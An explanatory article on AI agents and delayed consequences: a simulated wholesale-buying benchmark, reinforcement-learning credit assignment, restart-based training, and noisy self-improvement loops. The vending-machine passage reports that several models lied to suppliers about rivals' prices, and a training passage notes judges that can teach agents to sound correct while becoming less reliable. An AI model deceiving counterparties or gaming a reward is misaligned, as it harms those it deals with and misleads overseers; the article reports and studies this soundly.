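The agent starts a new conversation at 5 a.m. each day, keeping only a notebook it has written itself from earlier days. It can query the business's records, read suppliers' offers, place orders and update the notebook, with a limit of 60 steps a day. The simulator then runs the rest of the day, in which trucks arrive, account customers get their deliveries and the shop sells to walk-in shoppers for 16 hours.

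The agent can look up sales, stock and cash every morning. Its score comes only once, after day 89:

profit = revenue − cost of goods sold − waste − compensation for short deliveries − operating costs − a charge for lost customers

The last item applies if earlier short deliveries have shrunk customers' orders. The grader then deducts 30 per cent of the value of the orders lost in the 28 days after the quarter ends. Without this deduction, an agent could neglect its customers in the final weeks without hurting its score.

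### Costs that arrive late

The developers run each of six businesses under three conditions, which makes 18 tasks. In a normal quarter, account customers keep ordering whatever happens. In a customer-loss quarter, those who receive less than they ordered start to order less, and after three weeks of deliveries 10 per cent short, the business loses two-thirds of their orders. In a supplier-shock quarter, customers react the same way, and from day 21 the cheapest supplier also delivers late or cancels far more often.

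The three versions of a business look identical to the agent on day 0, so it cannot tell which kind of quarter it is in. If it behaves differently in one of them, the cause must be something it observed later, or chance.

The agent can switch on cover for its account customers. If it does, the simulator buys any missing produce at a local market at 6 a.m., for about two and a half times the wholesale price. Without cover, the customer goes short and the business pays 5 per cent compensation on the missing goods.

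Over a few days, buying cover for missing crates looks like a waste of money. Suppose a crate costs $10 wholesale and a restaurant pays $15 for it. Buying a missing crate locally for $25.40 loses $10.40, while leaving the restaurant short costs 75 cents. If the restaurant orders ten crates a day and one is always missing, going without cover saves about $200 over three weeks. But by then the restaurant is ordering two-thirds less, which costs about $33 a day in lost margin. That cancels the saving within a week and adds up to about $2,300 over the remaining 69 days of the quarter. Daily profit is prompt and accurate feedback, but for the first three weeks it is higher under the wrong choice.

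Relying on local purchases to cover shortages also leads to more shortages later, because these purchases use the same cash as wholesale orders. The agent has less to spend on next week's stock, runs short again and has to buy even more locally. An open model that the developers trained on the benchmark's records spent nearly $12,000 a quarter on local purchases in one business, and in 5 of 12 quarters it ran out of money for them.

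### Demand behind an empty shelf

Suppose shoppers want 100 kilos of tomatoes a day and the agent stocks 60. The log shows 60 kilos sold. An agent that orders whatever it sold the day before will order and sell 60 again, and this can continue for the whole quarter while every new record matches its forecast.

When demand varies, the error grows. Say shoppers want 80 kilos on half the days and 120 on the other half. An agent that stocks 100 sells 80 or 100, an average of 90. If it then stocks 90, its average sales fall to 85, and if it stocks 85, they fall to 82.5. Its orders fall towards 80, the lowest demand, although average demand is 100 throughout.

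The numbers in these logs are all correct, but they leave out any demand beyond the stock on the shelf. Statisticians call such data censored. More days of data do not help, as with the worn dial that always clicked at the wrong digit, though here the agent's own orders cause the error.

One remedy uses another column of the log, which records how long each product was out of stock:

estimated demand = amount sold × 16 / (16 − hours out of stock)

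If the shop sold 9 kilos on a day when the shelf was empty for 8 of its 16 opening hours, the estimated demand is 18 kilos. The formula assumes that shoppers arrive at a steady rate, and it cannot estimate demand for a product that was missing all day. It is a very small world model that predicts only how much would have sold if the shelf had stayed full.

The other remedy is for the agent to order more than it would based on its records and check whether anything is left at closing time. Leftover stock is the clearest sign that the shop has met demand. Trial and error works here as long as the agent makes some trials that could prove its forecast wrong and accepts a little waste.

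### Sixteen models against a fixed rule

For comparison, the developers wrote three buying programs that use no language model. The first, a fixed buying rule, estimates demand from the past 14 days, corrected for empty shelves, and orders enough from the cheapest supplier to last until the next delivery plus a day and a half. It keeps no notes and never changes. It earned an average of $6,412 a quarter. The second, a scripted expert, follows the practices of real wholesalers, using only information the agent can also see. It covers every account from the first morning, combines orders to save on delivery fees and holds enough stock to allow for delivery times. It earned $10,795. The third, a solver with perfect knowledge of the future, earned $16,923.

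The developers ran 16 models three times on each task, and 859 of the 864 runs produced a valid score. Only three models beat the fixed rule on average, and all 16 finished more than $3,000 behind the scripted expert. The table gives the average profit per quarter for a selection of the models.

| Buyer | All 18 tasks | Normal quarters | Customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
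| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |
| Grok 4.7 | −$4,722 | $5,711 | −$9,939 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

Much of the difference between models comes from the last column. In normal quarters Claude Opus 5.5 was only $650 behind the fixed rule, but when customers reacted to short deliveries it was almost $8,000 behind.

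The leaders' advantage is slim. In the quarters with delayed losses, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon beat the rule by a little over 2 per cent of sales, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that only just exclude zero. The interval for Claude Fable 5.2 includes zero.

The fixed rule is also a stronger baseline than its name suggests, because it corrects for empty shelves. The instructions given to the 16 models did not mention this correction, although the records showed the hours out of stock. The expert program has an even bigger advantage, because it protects all customers from the beginning and does not have to discover during the quarter that neglected ones leave. Both programs start with knowledge of how the business works that most of the models lack.

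### Notes that did not change the orders

The developers looked more closely at what the agents wrote and did in 485 runs across nine of the models. All nine bought less produce than the fixed rule, by 5 to 42 per cent by weight, and the runs that bought less tended to earn less. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. That alone does not prove that buying too little caused the losses, since an agent that is losing money also has less to spend on stock.

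The censored log does not fully explain the low orders, because the agents often stocked far less than their own sales forecasts. In 136 cases a model wrote down a sales forecast for a product, and in 107 of them (79 per cent) it then stocked less than 60 per cent of that amount. GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days running and that it would test a modest increase. It kept ordering well below what suppliers were offering, and broccoli ran out on nine of the next ten days.

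To test whether the agents had good reasons to hold back, such as a shortage of cash, the developers used the simulator's ability to return to any morning and replay the quarter with the same random events, so that only the orders differ. They took 50 cases in which a product had been missing for at least 25 per cent of the week's opening hours and GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written a note calling for more stock. The models had raised their orders in only 8 of the 50. When the developers replayed these episodes with the orders the notes called for, profit over the quarter rose by between 1.3 and 2.7 per cent of sales.

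That is a large gain, since the developers set costs so that a competent buyer earns about 3 per cent. The replay is also better evidence than the correlation because it changes the orders and holds chance fixed. But it covers only two models, and only weeks in which they had already written down the remedy. In *STOCKTAKE*, the simulation of an electronics importer, agents also diagnose problems without acting on them.

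### Falling orders and their cause

The developers examined 323 quarters in which short deliveries drove customers away. In 69 of them (21.4 per cent), the agent wrote down that customers were ordering less because of its short deliveries. It both wrote this down and extended cover to all six accounts within three mornings in only 12 quarters (3.7 per cent).

Both figures need some adjustment. Two of the nine models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, had covered nearly all their accounts by day 14 in customer-loss quarters, so they had little left to discover or correct. But even if the total excluded all of these two models' quarters, the 12 prompt responses would be less than 5 per cent of it. The count of diagnoses may also be too low, because most companies provide only a summary of a model's reasoning. In 91 decisions where GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had recorded in its notebook why it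 was holding back an order, the summary never included the reason.

The delay misled agents in individual runs. Grok 4.7 found no sign in eight days of history that short deliveries reduced later orders, so it decided to leave cover off until one appeared. Eight days was too short to reveal a decline that takes weeks. The decision did no harm in a normal quarter, but in the customer-loss version of the same business, orders from the accounts it left exposed fell to between 11 and 20 per cent of their usual level. Its notes on the last day still listed the effect as unverified.

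On day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 did notice falling orders, but it attributed them to weaker demand outside the business. It did not switch on cover until day 71. This was a failure of credit assignment. Weaker outside demand and the agent's own short deliveries would both have caused the same decline in orders, so the agent could not tell from its records which was responsible.

One run of Gemini 4 Argon did much better because it had set up a useful comparison almost by accident. On day 2 it covered two of the six accounts. By day 10 the other four had roughly halved their orders, while the two covered accounts were ordering as much as ever. A general fall in demand would have affected all six, so the agent could conclude that short deliveries were the cause without a theory of how restaurants choose suppliers. It covered the remaining four accounts that morning.

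Such runs were exceptions. To test whether agents generally learned to protect customers, the developers measured how much each model raised its cover between day 14 and day 88, and compared customer-loss quarters with normal ones. Claude Fable 5.1 raised its cover by 13 percentage points in customer-loss quarters but by 26 points in normal quarters, where there was nothing to learn, so the 13-point rise is not evidence of learning. None of the 15 models with available data showed a clearly larger rise when customers were leaving. But each model had only about 18 runs of each kind, so moderate learning could have gone undetected. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5.2, for example, runs from −4 to +44 points.

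An agent also cannot connect a late result to an early decision that it has forgotten. The simulator rejects any note longer than 4,000 bytes and returns instructions for saving it in pieces, but Gemini 4 Argon kept trying to rewrite its whole notebook at once. It recovered on the same day after only 44 per cent of these rejections, while every other model did so at least 91 per cent of the time. In 15 of its 54 runs it saved no notes for 40 days or more, and it scored far below its usual level in those runs.

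### One trade and a chosen set of dangers

All six businesses are versions of one simulated trade. The developers based demand on public sales data and consulted working wholesalers, but they chose the rules for how customers leave and how the supplier fails, and the size of the losses depends on those rules. A real restaurant might phone to complain after the first short delivery, and the agent could then learn of the problem without waiting three weeks.

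The developers also screened 42 candidate tasks for damage, keeping a mechanism only if ignoring it cost at least 0.25 per cent of normal sales in at least four of the six businesses and the buyer had a workable remedy. Four candidates failed, among them an outside fall in demand and a drop in the quality of a supplier's goods, which typically cost less than that. The results are therefore good evidence about how agents handle delayed losses that matter, but they cannot show how often a wholesaler would face them. Tasks drawn at random from ordinary trading would probably show smaller gaps between the models and the fixed rule.

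### Vending machines and a real shop

Feedback comes sooner in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. Card payments reach the agent's account within a day, so it can change a price and soon see what happens to sales. Some problems still appear late, such as a trusted supplier going out of business. In the latest results, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ended the year with an average of $15,515, GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. Grok 4.7 does well here but loses money as a wholesale buyer. Quicker feedback may be part of the reason, but a vending machine is also a much simpler business.

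Even with quick feedback, the agents don't come close to the best possible result. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's total. The final balance is also an imperfect measure because it leaves out the effects of dishonesty. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 all lied to suppliers, for example about rivals' prices, but the score includes no penalty for lost trust comparable to SMB Bench's charge for lost customers.

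Andon Labs also runs real businesses with AI agents. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, doubted humans could do much better with the vending machine in Anthropic's office, but said agents do worse in more complicated operations such as shops and cafés. One example is Andon Market, the company's San Francisco shop, which is managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Luna started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left after about five months, according to a reporter's account in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). It also dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written.

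Andon Labs ran a newer test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the businesses ran for 77 hours from 30 November 2026 and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, having spent little on advertising and sold nothing. The Claude businesses made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of about $203. Over 77 hours, profit mostly reflected how little each agent had spent, and the test ended too early to show whether any of the advertising would have paid for itself.

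## Learning which decision caused a result that arrives at the end

In one quarter of the wholesale simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand when its own short deliveries were the cause. One quarter's records were not enough to determine which explanation was right. A developer who trains an agent over many episodes has better evidence, because the agent's decisions and final scores vary between episodes. This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, requires more computation when it takes more episodes to separate the effect of one decision from the effects of all the others.

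### One score for every decision

The usual method relies on the policy gradient. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers, and the policy gradient is the direction of change in those numbers that raises the average final score fastest. To estimate it, the developer lets the agent run an episode, then makes every action in it slightly more likely if the final score was good and slightly less likely if it was bad. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, write the rule as

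∇J = E[ Σ<sub>t</sub> (R − b) ∇ log π(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) ]

Here J is the expected final score, E is an average over episodes and R is the final score of one episode. The baseline b is a reference score that does not depend on the action, such as the average score. The term π(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at step *t*, and ∇ log π is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest. The factor R − b is the same for every decision in the episode.

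The rule does not require a model of the environment. The probability of an episode is the product of the agent's probabilities of choosing each action and the environment's probabilities of responding as it did. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and changing the agent's parameters affects only the agent's terms. The environment's terms drop out of the gradient, so the developer needs only the final score.

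On average, a decision that has no effect on the score gets no credit. Suppose an agent facing such a decision chooses option A 70 per cent of the time and option B 30 per cent. In the simplest version of the rule, each choice of A pushes a parameter up by 0.3 × (R − b), and each choice of B pushes it down by 0.7 × (R − b). The average push is proportional to 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7, which is zero. If A does raise the score, episodes with A score higher on average, so the pushes no longer cancel and A becomes more likely. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that over enough episodes it averages out to the true gradient.

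### A hundred decisions and 400 episodes

The number of episodes needed can be very large. Suppose an episode consists of 100 decisions between two options. The better option adds 1 to the final score and the worse one subtracts 1, independently of every other decision, and the agent begins by choosing at random. The final score then averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10. An episode that scores +10 contains 55 right decisions and 45 wrong ones, and the rule makes all 100 choices more likely.

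To isolate one decision, the developer can compare *n* episodes in which the agent chose the first option with *n* in which it chose the second. The true difference in average score is 2. The other 99 decisions give each score a variance of 99, so the standard error of the difference (its typical random error) is √(2 × 99/*n*). The true difference equals two standard errors when the standard error is 1, which takes 198 episodes per option, or about 400 in all.

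The agent can use the same 400 episodes to evaluate all 100 of them if it varies each decision independently, though the wrong option will still look better by chance for about two of the 100. The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the length of the episode, so 1,000 decisions would take about 4,000 episodes. A real business would need about 99 years to run 400 quarters of 90 days one after another.

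A simulator can run many quarters at once, but each one still uses computing time. *T1* (2026), on training agents for long command-line tasks, reports that one batch of episodes uses hundreds of hours in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). If episodes are graded only pass or fail, the developer gets just one yes-or-no result from each.

Language-model agents run episodes of roughly this length. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, episodes averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The agents' decisions are also not independent, since an early mistake can determine the score for a whole episode, however good the later decisions are.

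### Comparing episodes in groups

A good baseline removes some of the noise. Suppose every episode in the example also earned 50 points whatever the agent did. Without a baseline, the rule would multiply each adjustment by a number near 50 and would take about 10,400 episodes instead of 400 to reach the same precision. Subtracting the average score as a baseline brings the number of episodes back to 400.

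Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, gets its baseline by running the same task several times. It credits every decision in an episode with

(R − group average) / group standard deviation

This corrects for the difficulty of the task but not for the noise from the other 99 decisions, because every decision in an episode still gets the same number.

The comparison also fails when every episode in the group gets the same result. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, a group of G episodes contains no success with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>G</sup>. *Tev* (2026) calculates that, with groups of eight, the agent learns nothing from 66 per cent of groups at a 5 per cent success rate and from 92 per cent at a 1 per cent success rate. Longer tasks are usually harder, so a larger share of groups is wasted as each episode takes more computation.

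A finer final score helps here. *T1* counts the individual checks an episode satisfies, so near misses score higher than complete failures. This assumes that the checks measure the real goal. A score that passes faulty work would train the agent to produce more of it.

### Rewards for single steps

In the 100-decision example, a single episode would be enough if a judge gave +1 or −1 after each decision. This makes step-level rewards attractive, but the judge must already know what each decision is worth, which is what the training was supposed to find out. A learned judge only approximates these values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that if the judge rewards steps that merely look plausible, the agent can learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

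Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, found that giving credit more often can hurt. Before each action, their agent writes a short assessment of its progress, which training can turn into a reward of +0.1, 0 or −0.1. They tested a small model on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy an item that fits a written request.

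| Use of the agent's own assessments | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO on the final result alone) | 32.0% |
| Guide the next action only | 49.2% |
| Guide actions and count as reward from the start | 39.7% |
| Guide actions, with the reward phased in and later out | 56.3% |

The agent's assessments were useful guidance from the start, but rewarding it for them that early lowered performance by almost ten points. An untrained agent judges its own progress poorly, and the reward made it pursue its mistaken judgements. Phasing the reward out at the end also helped, since an agent that keeps earning a bonus for positive assessments has a goal other than buying the right item. The comparison of schedules covers only one environment and one model.

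A developer can also get step-level credit without a judge. The GiGPO method finds decisions that the agent made in the same observed situation in different episodes and compares what followed. However, each comparison involves fewer episodes, and two situations that look the same may have different histories. In experiments on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that step-level credit alone scored 84.6 per cent and episode-level credit alone scored 85.9 per cent. An equal mixture of the two reached 93.1 per cent, and a mixture that gave step-level credit more weight wherever the model's response was more surprising reached 96.9 per cent. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each training run, which favours lucky results, but the last checkpoint of the best method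 still scored 96.1 per cent.

On harder tasks, step-level credit is less dependable. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Google model to do web research and tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. The model scored 34.3 per cent when trained with GRPO and 13.3 per cent with GiGPO. With a larger model on a different search task, GiGPO scored higher, at 38.2 per cent to GRPO's 33.3. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that how frequent rewards should be depends on the size of the model, and *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that training on outcomes alone can be enough for long interactive tasks.

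One likely reason for these mixed results is that step-level credit replaces some of the noise in the final score with consistent errors from a judge or a comparison, and training on more episodes only reinforces those errors.

### Judging actions in hindsight

A critic that waits until the end of the episode can use the outcome to estimate which actions mattered. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) has the model score the likelihood of each of its actions twice, once with the information it had at the time and once with the final observation added. The ratio of the two scores determines how much of the final reward the action receives. If a household task ended with a warm apple on the table, going to the microwave might look twice as likely in hindsight, while looking in the bin would not.

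With a small model, this method succeeded on 96.4 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 79.4 per cent of WebShop tasks, about five and a half percentage points more than GiGPO on each. Chakrabarti and Indurthi took the GiGPO figures from an earlier publication, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

The ratio can show that an action is relevant to the outcome, but not that the action caused it. Opus 5.5's theory about outside demand was also a plausible judgement made in hindsight. When an episode fails outright and the final reward is zero, the method also cannot identify the step that went wrong, because the weights multiply that reward and every weighted reward is zero.

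Yin and colleagues check hindsight judgements against other episodes. Their agent periodically summarises its work and cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. If several successful episodes cite the same search and no failed one does, that search gets extra credit. If only failed episodes cite it, it gets an extra penalty. If both successful and failed episodes cite it, it gets neither.

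On the search task with the larger model, this raised accuracy from GRPO's 33.3 per cent to 47.0 per cent. Some of the gain comes from the summaries, which keep the record short enough for the model to use; a method with summaries but no step-level credit reached 36.9 per cent. The extra penalties mattered most. Without them, accuracy was 34.9 per cent, so the citations alone had contributed little. The test had only 83 questions, but the gap between 47.0 and 36.9 per cent remained when results were averaged over three training runs.

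### Restarting from saved states

A developer can learn what a decision caused more directly by going back and deciding differently. If the developer saves the environment at decision 90 of the example and restarts from there, the first 90 decisions are identical in every run and add no noise. The remaining ten decisions still add noise, so about 20 runs per option are enough. The table assumes that the 100 decisions are spread evenly over a 90-day quarter and that the runs happen one after another.

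| Restart point | Decisions that add noise | Runs per option | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 100 | 200 | 99 years |
| Decision 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 years |
| Decision 90 | 10 | 20 | 1 year |

The time falls faster than the number of runs because each run is also shorter. But the savings are small for early decisions. A restart also gives information only about the decisions that follow it, while 400 full episodes give information about all 100 decisions. Restarting therefore works best when the developer can guess which few decisions matter.

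In *Branching Policy Optimization*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) guess that the decisions that matter most are those where the model was least certain what to do. Their method saves the environment at these points, tries several actions and runs each to the end. They prove that the resulting credit is unbiased and that restarting from the saved state removes exactly the part of the variance that comes from earlier events. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, a small model trained this way solved 29.8 per cent, compared with 24.0 per cent when trained with GRPO. Saving a state took about two seconds, compared with three minutes for an episode.

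Li and colleagues restart at up to four decisions per episode, try one alternative at each and credit the original action with the difference between the two final results. Given equal training time on the same hardware, their model solved 41.7 per cent of the same issues and one trained with GRPO solved 36.7 per cent, although GRPO had completed over 50 per cent more episodes. In shorter experiments, they raised the overhead of saving and restoring. Their method was still ahead at twice the original overhead and level with GRPO at four times.

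Both methods require a world that the developer can reset completely. *SPROUT* (2026), which trains software agents in a similar way, saves after each turn the whole file system and the agent's conversation so far, and forbids programs that keep running in the background. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) also saves a web browser's memory, but warns that a restored state may still develop differently if it involves outside services. A real wholesaler cannot return to day 60, because its customers will remember the short deliveries.

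### A wholesale buyer trained on archived mornings

The simulated wholesaler can be reset to any morning, and *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* uses this to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba. The developers took training data from four of the six simulated businesses, used the fifth to choose settings, and held out the sixth until the end.

Two simpler approaches had failed first. One rewarded single decisions about restocking onions, and the reward rose during training while profit over the full 90 days fell. Products on the same truck share a minimum order, stock ages over several days and all purchases draw on the same cash, so an order that looks good for onions can be bad for the business.

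The other approach was to copy good buyers. The developers collected 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable training runs of leading models and trained an earlier model, Qwen3.6, to reproduce them. It became much better at predicting the next piece of a transcript, but when it had to continue from day 60 in 24 test cases, 17 runs ended early. Eleven of these produced malformed commands, four broke the rules for using the tools and two exceeded the limit on output length. None of the 24 matched the profit of the archived run.

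The transcripts recorded what the leading models did but not their private reasoning, which the developers suggest was essential. The model trained to copy them learned to issue dozens of commands a day, or around a thousand over a month, without the reasoning that kept track of them. Even if only one command in a thousand contained a fatal error, about 63 per cent of such runs would fail.

The method that worked a little better used the archive as a set of starting points. The developers picked a morning between day 60 and day 85 of an archived run, restored the business as it was and let the model run it four times to the end of the quarter. A continuation scored 1 if it finished with more profit than the archived run and 0 if it earned less or broke down. The credit for each continuation was

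(score − group average) / group average

If one continuation in four wins, the average is 0.25, so the winner gets +3 and each loser gets −1. If all four win or all four lose, none of them gets any credit.

Scoring by dollars went wrong because a breakdown counted as a loss of $65,000. Suppose three continuations each lose $20,000 and the fourth breaks down. Each survivor is compared with the average of the other three, which is −$35,000, so its loss looks $15,000 better than expected. In a trial with dollar scores, the share of continuations that finished fell from 100 to 69 per cent over four rounds of training, while with win-or-lose scores it stayed at 94 per cent or higher. The two trials also scaled the credit differently, so the scores may not account for the whole difference.

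The win-or-lose score discards the size of each win. In one group, all four continuations lost money, and the archived run had lost $3,632. The two winners lost $2,725 and $2,883, and the two losers missed the winning threshold by only about $100 each. One loser had switched off its customers' cover and the other had run out of cash, so in this case the small differences in profit did reflect worse decisions. The training run had 64 continuations in 16 groups, and half of the groups gave no credit because all their continuations had the same result.

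### Results on the sealed business

The developers then ran the trained and untrained versions of the model on the sixth business for 12 quarters each. Both had the same instructions, which included covering every customer's orders from the first day.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Times per quarter the agent reversed its customer protection | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with losses above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
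| Recognition that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training barely changed what the model recognised, but it made the model stick to its decisions. In the untrained version's worst quarter, one customer placed a normal onion order after a partly short delivery. The model drew the wrong conclusion and switched off cover 31 times in two days. The resulting short deliveries cost it more than $4,000 in lost customers.

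The gain in profit was $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,700. Showing a gain of this size at two standard errors would take about 28 quarters of each version. The evidence was weaker on the fifth business, where the trained version earned $1,203 more on average only because the untrained version broke down in one quarter, which the developers counted as a loss of $25,000. Under their selection rule, they would have chosen the untrained version.

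The instructions made a much larger difference than the training. On the fifth business, before any reinforcement learning, the model lost an average of $8,599 a quarter with its original instructions and earned $1,216 with the final ones. Part of that gain came from rules that prevented breakdowns. The rest came from knowledge about the trade, such as how to estimate demand behind an empty shelf, and from rules that the developers had worked out from the records of the first four businesses. People had identified which decisions caused which results and written down what they learned, which gave the model a small written world model.

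The trained buyer still lost money because it kept its customers supplied by covering shortfalls at the local market's high prices. It held less than a day's stock on average, although suppliers took 1.3 days to deliver. About 90 per cent of its spending at the market went on produce it could have bought from wholesalers on credit. The developers think an instruction to limit stock contributed to the problem.

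Training had always begun on day 60 of the quarter or later, so it never tested how the agent stocked the business in the first two months. The developers propose also restarting from days 12 to 59. But if random events accumulate evenly, a restart on day 12 removes only about 13 per cent of the noise in a quarter's profit, and each run lasts almost as long as a full quarter.

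## Self-improvement loops that keep lucky scores

The wholesale buyer gained more from better instructions, which people wrote after studying its records, than from training. A language model can also improve its own instructions in a self-improvement loop. The model rewrites them, a program scores the new version on a set of test questions, and the loop keeps that version if it beats the current one. The feedback takes minutes and each answer is marked accurately, but the set of questions is often small, so the overall scores are noisy.

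Litao Hu of Meta and Yutong Tang of Microsoft measured the effect of this noise in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They used small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types of request (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). A loop usually starts from a one-sentence instruction. In each round, the model sees the current instruction and four mistakes made using it, then writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a selection set of questions and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction. It normally runs for 20 rounds with the same selection set. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 held-out questions.

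### How much luck a small test allows

A rewrite's measured gain is its score minus the current version's score on the same questions. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. If the versions differ on a share *q* of questions and the true gain is Δ, the typical random error of the measured gain is

error = √(v/n), where v = q − Δ²

Here *v* is the variance per question and *n* is the number of questions. In the experiments, *v* ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2. A value of 0.1 means the versions differ on roughly one question in ten. At that value, the error is √(0.1/16), or about 8 percentage points, with 16 questions and about 2 points with 256.

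The winner's curse is that the best of several noisy scores is too high on average. Suppose all four rewrites are as good as the current version. The highest of four draws from a bell curve is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring rewrite will appear, on average, about 8 points better with 16 questions and 2 points better with 256.

This calculation treats the four errors as independent, but all four rewrites are compared with the same current version. If that version happened to do badly on these questions, all four look better. Hu and Tang found that only about half of the variance was specific to each rewrite. With that correction, the best of four equal rewrites appears about 6 points better in a 16-question test.

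A loop that accepts only apparent gains overstates its progress even more when rewrites are harmful. Suppose a rewrite is truly 8 points worse and the measured difference has a standard error of 8 points. The rewrite will still look better about 16 per cent of the time, and in those cases the loop records an average gain of about 4 points while true accuracy falls by 8.

### Progress on paper

Most rewrites were harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, as it did at least three-quarters of the time on TREC. After that, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. Using a stronger model to write them made little difference. *Rehearse* (2026) reports a milder decline in logs from agents that optimise machine-learning programs. The share of changes that helped fell from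 70 per cent in the first two iterations to 43 per cent from the sixth onwards, and the average gain from a helpful change fell from 3.6 to 0.3 per cent. Real gains therefore become rarer and smaller during a run, while the noise stays the same size.

A loop can appear to progress even if none of its proposals is an improvement. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) considers the case where every version is equally good and the errors are independent. The second score is the highest so far with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. These probabilities add up to an average of 2.9 accepted changes in 25 tries, 4.2 in 99 and 6.5 in 1,000, and the apparent gain also grows with the number of tries.

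Twenty rounds of four rewrites, plus the starting version, give 81 scores. If all 81 versions are equally good, the highest score is on average 2.43 standard deviations too high. With *v* at 0.1 and independent errors, a score on 16 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/(2 × 16)), or 5.6 points, so the loop would record a gain of about 14 points without any real improvement. The same calculation gives about 7 points with 64 questions and 3 with 256. Hu and Tang measured 13.6, 7.2 and 1.7 points of accumulated luck in rounds 11 to 20. The match is partly a coincidence, because the calculation assumes equally good versions and most of their rewrites were worse than the current one. That probably explains why the measured luck was lower than calculated at 256 questions, where a harmful rewrite seldom looks good by chance.

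For their main study, they fixed the design and hypotheses before the first run and repeated each setting eight times. The table gives results for the simple rule of keeping whatever scores better. The excess is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Excess, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Excess, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
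| Smaller model, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| Larger model, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Smaller model, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Smaller model, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points too high. On Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points over the run, but held-out accuracy did not improve. More questions also led to better instructions on TREC, but not on the other two tasks.

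The problem also appeared with a newer model. Hu and Tang started a 2026 Qwen model from a competent instruction produced by one of its own earlier runs. With 16 questions, the loop recorded average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and 0.2. With 256 questions, it recorded gains of 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. They also tested GEPA, a published tool that improves instructions by having a model reflect on failures. When GEPA started from its own best program and used 16 questions to choose between versions, its scores indicated a gain of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

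### Why stricter rules did not win

Hu and Tang tried three rules that require stronger evidence before accepting a rewrite, and none beat the simple rule over whole runs.

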